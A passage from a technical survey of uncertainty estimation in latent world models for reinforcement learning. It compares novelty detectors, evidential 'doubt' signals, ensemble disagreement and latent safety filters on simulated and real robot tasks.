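Jones and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the latent states. With the usual encoder, states from the new table formed a cluster clearly apart from the familiar ones, so this encoder's failure doesn't look like feature collapse. With the frozen encoders, the two groups overlapped, but those agents coped far better, so the overlap was mostly harmless. The map alone couldn't have shown this, because harmful overlap would look the same.

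Park, Myung and colleagues (2026, *VIGOR*) tested more kinds of change, including moving videos behind the agent, coloured lights and a displaced camera. They added their training method, also called VIGOR, to both DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, trained the agents on clean images only, and averaged the returns over all the changes.

| Agent | Control tasks, original | With VIGOR | Robot-arm tasks, original | With VIGOR |
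|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 768 | 64 | 98 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 778 | 40 | 132 |

The averages hide some near-total failures. With a video covering everything except the agent's body, TD-MPC2's normalised score was about 0.05.

VIGOR blends half of its training frames with unrelated photographs. The encoder has to give a blended frame nearly the same features as the ordinary version, and the dynamics, starting from the blended frame, have to predict the encodings of the ordinary frames that follow. On two robot-arm tasks, removing the encoder requirement reduced performance to 88% of the full method's level, and removing the dynamics requirement reduced it to 46%. Small differences that the encoder leaves between the two versions evidently matter a lot once the dynamics have processed them.

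Park and colleagues point out that a moment of glare can also distort DreamerV3's later latent states through the model's memory, after the image has cleared.

VIGOR deliberately makes the encoder ignore disturbances, so a detector of unfamiliar latent states has less to detect. This is fine when the disturbance is only scenery, such as a half-transparent photograph that leaves the block visible, but not when a person stands in front of the block and hides it.

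Another approach is to keep training the encoder after deployment. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2021) does this in an agent without a world model by training it to infer its own action from consecutive frames, which requires no reward. Continuing to train the encoder is riskier in a world model if the dynamics stay fixed, because the dynamics were trained on the old encoder's latents. Learning to infer actions also does little to make the encoder retain information about an obstacle that the robot has not yet touched.

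Neither Jones and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report ensemble disagreement. The new table produced unfamiliar latent states in the usual encoder, so an ensemble might well have disagreed about them. The closest measurement is from Khan and Šiljak's lighting test, in which disagreement rose by 13% with a frozen encoder.

### Rejecting images that surprise the model

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built a detector for DreamerV2 on surprise, measured as the divergence between posterior and prior. The detector treats a frame as normal while

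$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t|h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big)\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t|h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t|h_t,o_t)\,\|\,q(z_t|h_0,o_t)\big)
$$

where $h_0$ is an empty memory. The right side measures how much the image helps a model that has forgotten everything else. If an ordinary frame gives a surprise of 1 and the two terms on the right are 20 and 4, the limit is 16 and nothing happens. If a strange frame gives a surprise of 15 and terms of 18 and 9, the limit drops to 9 and the alarm goes off. Nobody has to choose a threshold.

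The false alarm rate in unchanged environments was at most 1%. The table gives the AUROC for separating changed from unchanged steps, using either surprise or an alternative score that compares the images decoded from the prior and posterior.

| Change | Surprise | Decoded images |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway (Atari): cars turn invisible | ≥0.99 | ≥0.99 |
| Walker: more friction | ≥0.99 | 0.96 |
| Walker: strong noise | 0.91 | 0.55 |
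| Walker: weak noise | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Humanoid: strong noise | ≥0.99 | 0.37 |
| Quadruped: more damping | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Surprise detected some changes in physics that cannot be seen in a single frame, but it did no better than chance on changes to the quadruped's damping. The invisible cars are an encouraging case, because the model had predicted cars and the images showed none.

In a different test, an agent that had always crossed a small grid world from left to right encountered a goal that no longer worked. The detector mostly flagged the agent's first look back through an open door, a view that had always been possible but that the agent had never sought out. Only 49% of the detector's decisions were correct, compared with 91% after training from both sides of the door.

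*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent discard suspect input. When there are several sensors, DreamerV3 first encodes each sensor's data alone, with the others blanked out, and computes the surprise. It then starts again from the full set and blanks out the sensors one after another, beginning with the most surprising. The agent acts on the latent state that gave the lowest surprise. For six sensors, this takes 12 passes through the encoder, compared with 64 for trying every combination. Training also blanks out random sensors to prepare the model for missing data.

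In driving and navigation simulators, the method's score generally fell least as sensors failed through noise, glare or jitter, though at least one sensor always stayed intact. But blanking the sensor that most contradicts the model can remove accurate input. On a slippery floor, a camera that correctly shows the block sliding would contradict the model, so the agent would blank it first. A sensor that shows very little may also have the lowest surprise, because an uninformative input leaves the prediction unchanged.

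With one camera, the agent uses reconstruction error instead. The model encodes the frame with an empty memory, reconstructs it and measures the average difference per pixel. If the difference is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent reconstructs the frame using its memory and tests this cleaned-up version. If that version also fails, the agent ignores the camera and acts on the prior. When a good frame arrives after a run of rejected ones, the agent resets its memory.

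This agent had the highest scores in a four-lane driving task under all the corruptions tested. In its appendix, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* compares surprise with alternative rejection scores. With 75% of the frames corrupted by Gaussian noise, an agent using a classifier trained to recognise that noise earned 572 points, while one using surprise earned 242. Under glare, which the classifier had never seen, the agent using the classifier earned −578 and the one using surprise earned 100. Results varied widely between runs, but the pattern is consistent with what one would expect of a detector trained on one kind of fault.

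The method also raised a visual quality score for video generated by Cosmos, a large video model, from 0.755 to 0.810 on corrupted recordings of a robot pouring a drink. The test did not use the generated video to control a robot.

The single-camera design creates two weaknesses. An agent that rejects most frames is driving on an imagined rollout, so it is subject to the drift that Berger and colleagues measured. The decoder that produces the cleaned-up frame learned to generate ordinary traffic, so it could turn a badly misread frame into a plausible road with the cars in the wrong places, and that frame could pass the second test.

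### Distance, density and reconstruction error

Feature distance compares a latent state with those of the training frames. It would detect the separate cluster that the new table produced in DreamerV3's usual encoder. However, it misses harmful feature collapse and gives false alarms when an encoder records harmless scenery.

Density is a refinement. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2023), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class of training images and treat low density as epistemic uncertainty. Because collapse would ruin this, they also constrain the encoder during training, so that distances between images roughly survive the encoding:

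$$
m\,\|o-o'\|\;\le\;\|\mathrm{enc}(o)-\mathrm{enc}(o')\|\;\le\;M\,\|o-o'\|
$$

The left half forbids two different images from sharing features. A world model can't satisfy this for all images. A 64-by-64 colour frame has 12,288 numbers and LeWorldModel's latent state has 192, and no continuous function can map one to the other without giving some different images the same features. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much a change matters. Moving the Push-T pusher changes about 20 pixels, while dimming the lamp changes all 4,096.

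An older approach skips the encoder and measures how likely the image is under a generative model. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that this can fail badly. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. Later work traced much of the problem to low-level image statistics. Serrà and colleagues found in 2020 that simple images receive high likelihoods, and that correcting for an image's complexity helps. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in the same year that one family of models learns mostly how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in all natural images. Zollicoffer and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that detecting unfamiliar data can be impossible.

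Reconstruction error compares the decoded image with the real one, so it can reveal encoder mistakes that aren't apparent from the latent state. If the encoder puts the wrong walls into a maze, as in the experiments by Hansen and Wang, the reconstructed maze won't match the frame. But the error is averaged over pixels, so a missing pusher barely changes it. The error will also be low on unfamiliar scenes if the decoder can reconstruct almost any image.

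A planner has no real image of the future to compare with. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, therefore reconstruct the predicted latent states themselves. They train a variational autoencoder on the DINOv2 features of the training images and add its error to the cost of a plan in DINO-WM:

$$
L=\big\|\hat z_T-z_{\text{goal}}\big\|^2+w\sum_t\big\|\hat z_t-\mathrm{VAE}(\hat z_t)\big\|^2
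$$

In tests with a simulated arm and deliberately small training sets, the penalty reduced the final distance to the goal from 9.23 to 5.37 for a cloth, from 1.39 to 1.01 for a rope and from 0.39 to 0.36 for a heap of particles. These figures are averages over five scenes, using the best of four penalty weights for each material. One of the other weights made the particle result worse than plain DINO-WM's. The penalty keeps plans near familiar states, but it can't detect the error when the encoder misreads the first frame as a familiar state, or when the predicted rollout drifts back to familiar states while the real rope does something else.

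None of these detectors checks whether an image is current, so they would all miss a camera feed frozen on an ordinary frame.

### Hazards that the camera cannot show

A latent safety filter uses a world model to predict which actions will lead to failure, and overrules them. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced one in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) and tried it on a robot handling an open bag of Skittles. They acknowledge that the robot's cameras can't show where the Skittles are inside the bag.

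Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this problem with two cooking tasks on a real robot arm. In the first, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax passes 72°C. An ordinary camera shows some melting but not the temperature. In 20 trials, a filter trained on ordinary images left the pan on the hotplate 85% of the time. A filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time.

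In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. A spill is obvious once it happens, but nothing in the image beforehand shows whether one will occur. The team ran 50 pours with a full bottle and recorded the predicted probability of a spill just before each pour. The camera-only model predicted a probability below 20% in more than half of the pours, while a model with a touch sensor on the gripper did so only once.

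The training data contained equal numbers of full and empty bottles, so a bottle's contents are a source of aleatoric uncertainty for a model that receives only images. The members of an ensemble would not be expected to disagree about them. A predictor that outputs a single future may also average the two outcomes into one that its failure classifier labels as a safe pour, though Kim and colleagues did not test this.

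To measure how much an image reveals about safety, they estimate

$$
\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}
$$

where $Y$ is the label "safe" or "unsafe" and $X$ is the image. The result is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the image removes. For the wax, it was 0.22 with the ordinary camera and 0.80 with infrared. Plain accuracy makes the gap look much smaller, at 87% against 97%, because most frames are safe and always answering "safe" is usually right. The estimate comes from a linear probe on the encoder's output, so a low value could also mean that the encoder dropped something visible.

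For the rice, the ordinary camera scored 0.96, because the label describes the present and a spill is visible once it starts. Finding this kind of gap requires comparing predicted outcomes with real ones in rollouts.

The team tried a remedy for each task. For the wax, they trained a model that sees only ordinary images but must also reconstruct the infrared image. It still couldn't infer the temperature, and its share of removed uncertainty was 0.15. Yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model seems to have learned from the infrared target that lifting a pan cools it, which holds whatever the current temperature. Without a temperature reading, the filter acted earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

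For the rice, they used conformal prediction to choose the spill probability above which the robot refuses to pour, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, the robot then spilled in 14% of trials with either model. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the model with the touch sensor allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only model allowed 18%. Calibration made the camera-only robot about as safe, but without touch information it refused many more harmless pours.

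### Hazards that the encoder drops

A better encoder can recover an obstacle that is visible in the image, but not the temperature of wax when the image doesn't show it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures what a safety filter loses when the encoder has discarded a visible obstacle.

They begin with logged transitions, each labelled safe or hazardous by what happened next, and sort them into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. If a cell contains both kinds, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazards only by refusing the safe actions as well. With $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards in cell $j$, the overlap is

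$$
D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}
$$

Mootz and colleagues prove that any such filter must reject at least this share of the safe transitions to avoid accepting any logged hazard. The measure is strict because a single hazard makes every safe transition in its cell count toward the overlap. If one cell holds 90 safe transitions and one hazard, and another holds 10 safe transitions and no hazards, the overlap is 0.9.

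In their test, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze in which a block appears at a random place. The encoder receives two camera frames showing the block, along with the ball's position and velocity as numbers. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The data contain 3,000 episodes of random actions.

The study compares three ways of using the safety labels. The first trains a classifier on the latent state of an already trained world model, the second adds the labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate small encoder on the labels alone. Conformal calibration sets each filter to accept about 2% of all hazards. As a further check, the team built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so the same action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

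| Filter's input | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent state | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Latent state trained with labels | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The world model's latent state barely represented the block. Moving the block changed the latent state by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes. Predictions from dynamics heads using that latent state would therefore disagree equally before and after the move, regardless of how the block was about to affect the ball.

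One likely reason is that the encoder had little need to represent the block. It received the ball's motion directly and was trained to predict the next latent state and infer actions. Mootz and colleagues cite a related finding that an encoder can fully meet the objective of predicting its own next latent state while discarding every unstable part of a system, such as the lean of a falling pole. A model that had to find the ball in the images might have kept more of the scene.

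An average guarantee can also mislead. The calibrated filter on the world model's latent state accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, but still met its 2% target over all hazards because most of them involve walls.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. With the separate encoder, it reached just as many goals, while wall contacts fell to 6% and block contacts to 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, largely because they stopped the ball so often that it never reached the goal.

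Missing information doesn't explain all of these differences. A similarly trained classifier given the exact positions of ball and block still refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. So part of the separate encoder's advantage is that a small classifier can easily use the information in the form it provides. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to about 0.85 for the world model's latent state and 0.37 for the separate encoder, though the order stayed the same. The scene pairs are firmer evidence because they test for the block alone and don't depend on how the cells are defined.

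## Head-to-head comparisons of uncertainty signals

When an uncertainty signal fails on one world model, the fault may lie in the signal or in the model, and telling which requires testing many signals on several models. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their own signal, called doubt, with seventeen others on four world models. Doubt performed best in every comparison. Ensemble disagreement did well on some models but worse than chance on others.

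### Seventeen signals on four models

All four models represent the latent state as categorical variables with 16 or 32 classes each. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer predict the next state with a recurrent network, while EMERALD and OC-STORM use a transformer. R2-Dreamer learns its latent state without reconstructing images.

The signals differ in what they use as input:

| Input | Signals |
|---|---|
| Predicted distribution | Entropy; one minus the largest probability; the doubt formula applied to an unmodified model |
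| Features of the current state or image | Two distances to the training states; random network distillation on the state and on the image; an evidential head (explained below) |
| Several predictions | Five latent heads; three complete models; three samples from one model; dropout; random variation of the weights (Laplace); four earlier snapshots |
| The frame that arrives | Divergence between posterior and prior; reconstruction error; error of the one-step prediction |

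Dropout and the Laplace method each need 20 passes through the network, and three complete models take three times as much compute as one. Doubt needs no extra pass. Each of the two main tests covers eleven of the seventeen signals, with results averaged over five training runs.

### A newly opened room

In the first test, an agent learns to navigate a first-person maze with one room sealed off. The researchers then open the room. Its walls have familiar textures, so only the layout is new. A script follows the same routes through both maps, and AUROC measures how well each signal separates frames of the opened room from familiar ones.

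| Signal | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | EMERALD | OC-STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Entropy | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Five latent heads | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Three complete models | 0.21 | – | – | – |
| Divergence of posterior and prior | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| One-step prediction error | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

A value below 0.5 means the signal was usually lower in the new room. Wen and colleagues explain that the model makes sharp predictions there because the walls are familiar, so by most signals the room appears more familiar than the rest of the maze.

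The last row suggests another reading, because the one-step prediction error was much lower in the new room on three of the four models. Perhaps the room's frames are plain and easy to predict. If so, a disagreement measure that falls there is tracking the error correctly, and the test penalises it for that. This fits Khan and Šiljak's view that disagreement measures difficulty rather than novelty. But image error is a crude standard, because a model can draw a wall accurately and still be wrong about where the opening leads. Since the test scores signals only on detecting a new place, it doesn't show which ones detect a wrong prediction.

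The three complete models have separate encoders, which is rare for an ensemble, so the mathematical limit on shared encoders doesn't apply to them. Their disagreement still fell in the new room, and it fell more than disagreement among the five heads.

### Random actions in imagination

The second test starts imagined rollouts from real states and replaces the actions with random ones. The score is the signal's value under random actions divided by its value under the original actions, so a score of 1 means the signal did not change. Each cell below gives this ratio for the five latent heads, then for doubt. Crafter is a survival game in a randomly generated world.

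| Model | Walker | Cheetah | Pendulum | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.04 / 1.30 | 1.04 / 2.33 | 0.91 / 1.33 | 1.01 / 1.49 |
| R2-Dreamer | 1.33 / 3.11 | 1.04 / 2.76 | 0.96 / 1.53 | 1.04 / 1.15 |
| EMERALD | 1.53 / 3.13 | 1.72 / 3.67 | 1.34 / 2.06 | 1.01 / 1.34 |
| OC-STORM | 4.18 / 5.62 | 2.18 / 4.30 | 0.86 / 2.29 | 1.35 / over 2 |

Disagreement barely changes on DreamerV3 but quadruples on OC-STORM's walker. On both walker and cheetah, it changes more in the two transformer models than in the two recurrent ones. The maze results also differ by architecture, with the latent heads scoring above chance only on the transformers. One possible reason is that a recurrent network compresses all past actions into a memory of limited size, while a transformer can still use each past action separately. A strange action may therefore affect a transformer's prediction more.

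This guess rests on four models, which come from four code bases and differ in many other ways. OC-STORM's pendulum does not fit the pattern. The cause may also have little to do with ensembles, because on OC-STORM's walker the entropy of a single prediction rose by a factor of 2.74 and the variation under dropout by a factor of 4.37. Isolating the cause would require swapping the recurrent network for a transformer and changing nothing else.

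Other signals depend on the model just as strongly. On cheetah, a distance to the training states rose 2.58 times with EMERALD but only 1.12 times with OC-STORM. A ranking of signals on DreamerV3 is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another model. The flat disagreement that Berger and colleagues found in an RSSM is also weak evidence about other models.

The ratios are also a poor way to compare signals. A signal that always goes from 100 to 104 separates the two cases perfectly but has a ratio of only 1.04. Squaring a signal squares its ratio, so a variance that rises by a factor of 4.18 corresponds to a standard deviation that rises by a factor of only about 2. And the test doesn't measure how much worse the predictions became under random actions.

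### How doubt works

Wen and colleagues build doubt into the network that predicts the next latent state. They call the modified model LucidWM. For each categorical variable, it works as follows:

1. The network outputs one raw score, or logit, per class. A smooth function turns each score into a non-negative number $e_i$, the evidence for class $i$.
2. The evidence, plus a small prior weight $W$ spread evenly over the $K$ classes, defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. With $S$ for the total evidence, the doubt is the prior's share:

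$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

3. The prediction mixes the proportions of the evidence with a uniform distribution, in shares set by the doubt:

$$p_i=(1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S}+\frac{u}{K}$$

4. During training, a penalty pulls the evidence towards zero everywhere. Only recorded transitions pull it back up.

Suppose the same state and action have occurred eight times, and the next state was in the first of three classes six times, the second twice and the third never. With $W=2$, this evidence of (6, 2, 0) gives a doubt of 0.2 and a prediction of (0.67, 0.27, 0.07). A state-action pair that has never occurred should have no evidence and a doubt of 1, even if the state and the action have each occurred in other pairs. DreamerV3's ordinary network mixes a fixed 1% of the uniform distribution into its predictions, which is equivalent to having 198 units of evidence for every transition.

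The penalty is necessary because the predicted probabilities don't determine the total evidence. Evidence of (12.7, 4.7, 0.7) gives the same three probabilities with half the uncertainty, so a loss that only compares predictions with outcomes has the same value for both.

LucidWM also changes how a new image enters the latent state. A layer computes evidence from the image alone, and the model adds it to the evidence behind the prediction, so a new image can only lower the doubt. In the example, an image that adds four units of evidence lowers the doubt from 0.20 to 0.14 whether the units go to the first class or to the third, which had never occurred. Surprise would be very different in the two cases. On a slippery floor, the doubt would rise only if the situation that follows has little evidence behind it, not merely because the image contradicts the prediction.

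Over a rollout, the model turns doubt into trust and multiplies it. With $\bar u_k$ for the average doubt over all variables at step $k$, and $\varepsilon=0.01$ for the lowest doubt allowed,

$$\tau_k=\frac{1-\bar u_k}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad C_n=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\tau_k$$

If the doubt is 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 elsewhere, trust drops to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, and it stays there even if the rollout drifts back to familiar states. This addresses the weakness of step-by-step checks in the Berger study. The team also considered passing the doubt from each imagined state to the next. On a trained cheetah model, this gave the same value at step 15 as at step 1, so it lost the history that multiplication preserves.

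Training uses trust much as ELVIS uses its critics' spread. When trust is lower at a step, the estimated return relies more on the critic and less on the rest of the rollout. Planning multiplies the imagined rewards by trust.

### Alarms, detours and rollout depth

In the opened maze, doubt on DreamerV3 raised an alarm on 25 of 29 walks through the new room. On ten further walks, it raised an alarm on eight, and the three complete models raised none. In the cheetah task, an alarm preceded each of 20 consecutive falls by a median of four steps, while the entropy of the same predictions raised no alarm. The paper doesn't report how often the cheetah alarm went off without a fall.

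Doubt also rose when the team repainted the walls of a room and changed nothing else. In one run, the repainted area was the far half of a dead end. A rule made the agent turn around once doubt had stayed above its alarm threshold for three frames. The agent reached its goal in 190 steps with the rule and 362 without it. Without the rule, it circled in the repainted room for a long time, so the paint may have confused it. But turning around is the right move in any dead end. If the goal had been behind the repainted walls, the same rule would have slowed the agent down.

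In a broader test in Crafter, the agent chose among eight imagined futures at every step. Weighting them by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps over 50 runs. The gain is small and, as with reward penalties, some of it could come from general caution.

The most useful experiment for judging rollouts compares trust with the step number. Wen and colleagues imagined 15 steps from each of 480 real states, discarded the fifth of all steps with the lowest trust, and measured how much the average prediction error of the rest fell. Discarding the deepest steps worked about as well, because errors grow with depth. The team then ranked only steps at the same depth against each other, where the step number gives no information. Averaged over ten training runs on four control tasks, the error fell by these amounts:

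| Ranking used to discard steps | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Trust over the whole rollout | 11.0% |
| Trust over two steps | 9.3% |
| Doubt at one step | 6.8% |
| Entropy | 3.6% |
| Step number | 0.0% |

Trust therefore carries a little information about error beyond what depth provides. The comparison omits ensemble disagreement, so it can't show whether doubt is better than disagreement at finding wrong predictions rather than new places. Some models in the control tasks also receive body measurements instead of images, so the averages don't reflect only learning from pixels.

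Estimated uncertainty doesn't give the size of an error either. Between 48,000 and 180,000 training steps, one cheetah model's one-step error fell almost 25-fold, while its estimated uncertainty only halved.

### Can a network count its own evidence?

The method's inventors ran these comparisons themselves, and the first test uses one maze with one hidden room. The comparison also confounds the choice of signal with the effect of retraining, because doubt is computed from a retrained model and the other signals from unmodified ones. Applying the doubt formula to the unmodified models gave an AUROC of only 0.24 to 0.75 in the maze, so the retraining matters. Disagreement might also improve with latent heads attached to the retrained model, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

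A deeper objection applies to evidential networks in general, which output the parameters of a distribution over probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that a common way of training them doesn't reward faithful uncertainty estimates. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times out of 10. The loss is lowest when the predicted distribution puts all its weight on a 0.7 probability of heads. The best output is the same after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, so it doesn't reflect the amount of data. Bengs et al. add that the data contain no true values of epistemic uncertainty to train on.

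In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) examined losses that depend only on the average prediction. These losses leave the total evidence undetermined, so the added penalty fixes an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. In a small classification problem, they retrained an ordinary network on 100 fresh datasets to measure how much its predictions varied. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from that variation, especially where there were no data.

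Wen and colleagues accept that fitting the data can't set the total, but argue that their penalty can. In their analysis, the penalty counts once for each combination of state and action, while the fit counts once for each recorded transition, so the penalty's influence shrinks as data accumulate. In the example with eight transitions, the penalty leaves the doubt at about 0.24 instead of 0.20. A combination that never occurred keeps a doubt of 1.

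The proof treats every combination separately, as in a table, whereas a network shares its weights across all of them. It also implies that, at the optimum, the doubt always equals $K$ times the smallest predicted probability, which is 3 × 0.067 = 0.2 in the example, ignoring the penalty's small effect. Two transitions with the same prediction would then have the same doubt, however different the experience behind them. The method is meant to separate such cases, so evidence that it does so has to come from the experiments rather than the proof.

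For the same reason, doubt can include aleatoric uncertainty. If three outcomes are equally likely, the smallest probability is a third and doubt stays at 1 even after a million trials. With 32 classes this matters less, because noise that affects only a few classes leaves the smallest probability near zero.

Critics and defenders of evidential networks partly agree. Jürgens and colleagues grant that the networks can rank inputs well enough to detect unfamiliar ones. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) say the same in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, and recommend adding uncertainty about the model itself, which takes more computation. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend the approach in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. They interpret the signal as uncertainty about the outcome distribution for a given input, but accept that it need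 not vanish with unlimited data. The maze results are consistent with these views, since they show that the signal detects novelty well, which doesn't require its numerical values to be correct.

Hoarau (2026) notes in *Can we trust our models?* that ensembles have critics too. He proposes a test for classifiers, applicable to both methods, that checks whether the variance among a model's predicted probabilities matches their average squared distance from the true frequency.

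Like ensemble disagreement, doubt depends only on the latent state and the action, so neither signal can distinguish two situations that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

### One model, several value estimates

An agent with a single world model and a single critic can also obtain a kind of ensemble for free. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimate the value of a state by imagining $k$ steps, adding up the predicted rewards and asking the critic for the rest:

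$$\hat v^{\,k}(s)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{i}\,\hat r_{i+1}+\gamma^{k}\,\hat v(s_k)$$

If the model and the critic are both right, the value estimate is the same on average for any number of imagined steps $k$. The signal is the standard deviation of the estimates across several values of $k$. Suppose there is no discount and the critic values a familiar state at 10. One imagined step gives a reward of 1 and a state worth 9, and a second gives another reward of 1 and a state worth 8. All three estimates are 10, so the signal is zero. In an unfamiliar state, the estimates might be 10, 7 and 4, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

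The signal is in units of reward, so it isn't affected by details of the scene that change neither reward nor value. In five video games with many levels, it was higher on unseen levels than on training levels, and the gap narrowed as the agent trained on more levels. Filos and colleagues also used it for exploration with Dreamer, on an image-based walker task that gave no reward below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, plain Dreamer scored 570 out of 1,000, an ensemble of world models 730, an ensemble of critics 980 and the single-model signal 1,000. These scores are averages of three runs, and Filos and colleagues said that beating explicit ensembles was not their aim.

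Model errors are hard to detect in Dreamer because its critic learns only from imagined rollouts, so training makes the critic consistent with the model even when the model is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that a falling walker will recover, the critic learns to value the fall as if recovery will follow, and its estimate agrees with the model's prediction. A critic that learns from real rewards provides a more independent signal.

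### Signals that predict hallucinated video

Hansen and Wang come closer to measuring error directly, because they compare their signals with the quality of predicted video. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination. The encoder and decoder can misrepresent the scene, as with the false maze walls. The predicted dynamics can fail to reflect the action. A rollout can also drift into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

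They designed one signal for each type of failure. The round trip through the decoder and encoder is meant to detect misrepresented scenes. For ignored actions, they use flow instability. Their model produces each latent state by removing noise in several small steps, and flow instability measures how much its estimate of the final result still changes during the later steps. For drifting rollouts, they repeat the prediction with different random noise and take the variance. They also scale these two signals by the typical motion in the task, since fast scenes raise every signal.

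Across 9,000 held-out sequences from 200 tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality. The table gives each signal's AUROC for identifying tasks where the model ignores actions, and tasks where its rollouts are no better than repeating the last frame.

| Signal | Ignores actions | No better than last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
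| Variance across noise samples | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Motion alone does well in the last column partly because of how the label is defined, since repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves. All three signals detect both failures about equally well, which Hansen and Wang take as a sign that the signals track something real. It also means that you can't tell from a high value which part of the model is at fault.

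The AUROC figures measure how well the signals separate tasks, but a planner has to separate rollouts within one task. The correlation of −0.80 is also computed across sequences from all 200 tasks, so it may partly reflect differences between easy and hard tasks.

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes from gaps in the training data. The weak result for the number of training frames suggests that the variety of states and actions matters more than quantity. As a test, they used the round-trip signal as an exploration reward on ten unseen tasks and collected 50 recordings per task. Retraining on these raised the average planning score from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228, and expert recordings raised it to 0.362.

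## Robot safety filters that act on latent uncertainty

A latent safety filter checks whether a robot's next action is safe, so a misleading uncertainty signal can lead to physical damage. Several groups have tested these filters on real robot arms, with and without a measure of uncertainty.

### How a filter decides to step in

Building a filter starts with a failure classifier, a small network trained on labelled recordings. It gives every latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if something has already gone wrong, such as a block lying on the floor. Since the robot has to act before that happens, the filter also learns a safety value $V(z)$. This is the lowest margin the robot will meet from $z$ onwards if it does its best to avoid failure:

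$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a V(\hat z')\Big\}$$

Here $\hat z'$ is the predicted latent state after action $a$. (Training uses a discounted version.) Control engineers call this Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis.

Suppose a block is sliding towards the edge of a table and the margin is 0.9. If the robot stops the block now, the lowest future margin is 0.7. If it waits, the block will fall and the margin will drop to −0.8. The value is therefore 0.7. One step later, the robot can no longer reach the block in time, so the value is −0.8. The classifier alone would still label this state safe, because the block is on the table and the margin is 0.6.

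The filter learns $V$ in imagined rollouts that start from recorded frames, along with a fallback policy that picks the highest-value action. During operation, another policy or a human operator proposes an action. The filter predicts one step ahead and lets the action through if $V(\hat z')$ exceeds a small threshold $\delta$. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

The filter predicts only one step ahead during operation, but $V$ already contains errors from longer rollouts. If the model's imagined rollouts can show a falling walker recovering, as Berger and colleagues suspect, $V$ will be too high near a fall and the filter will intervene too late.

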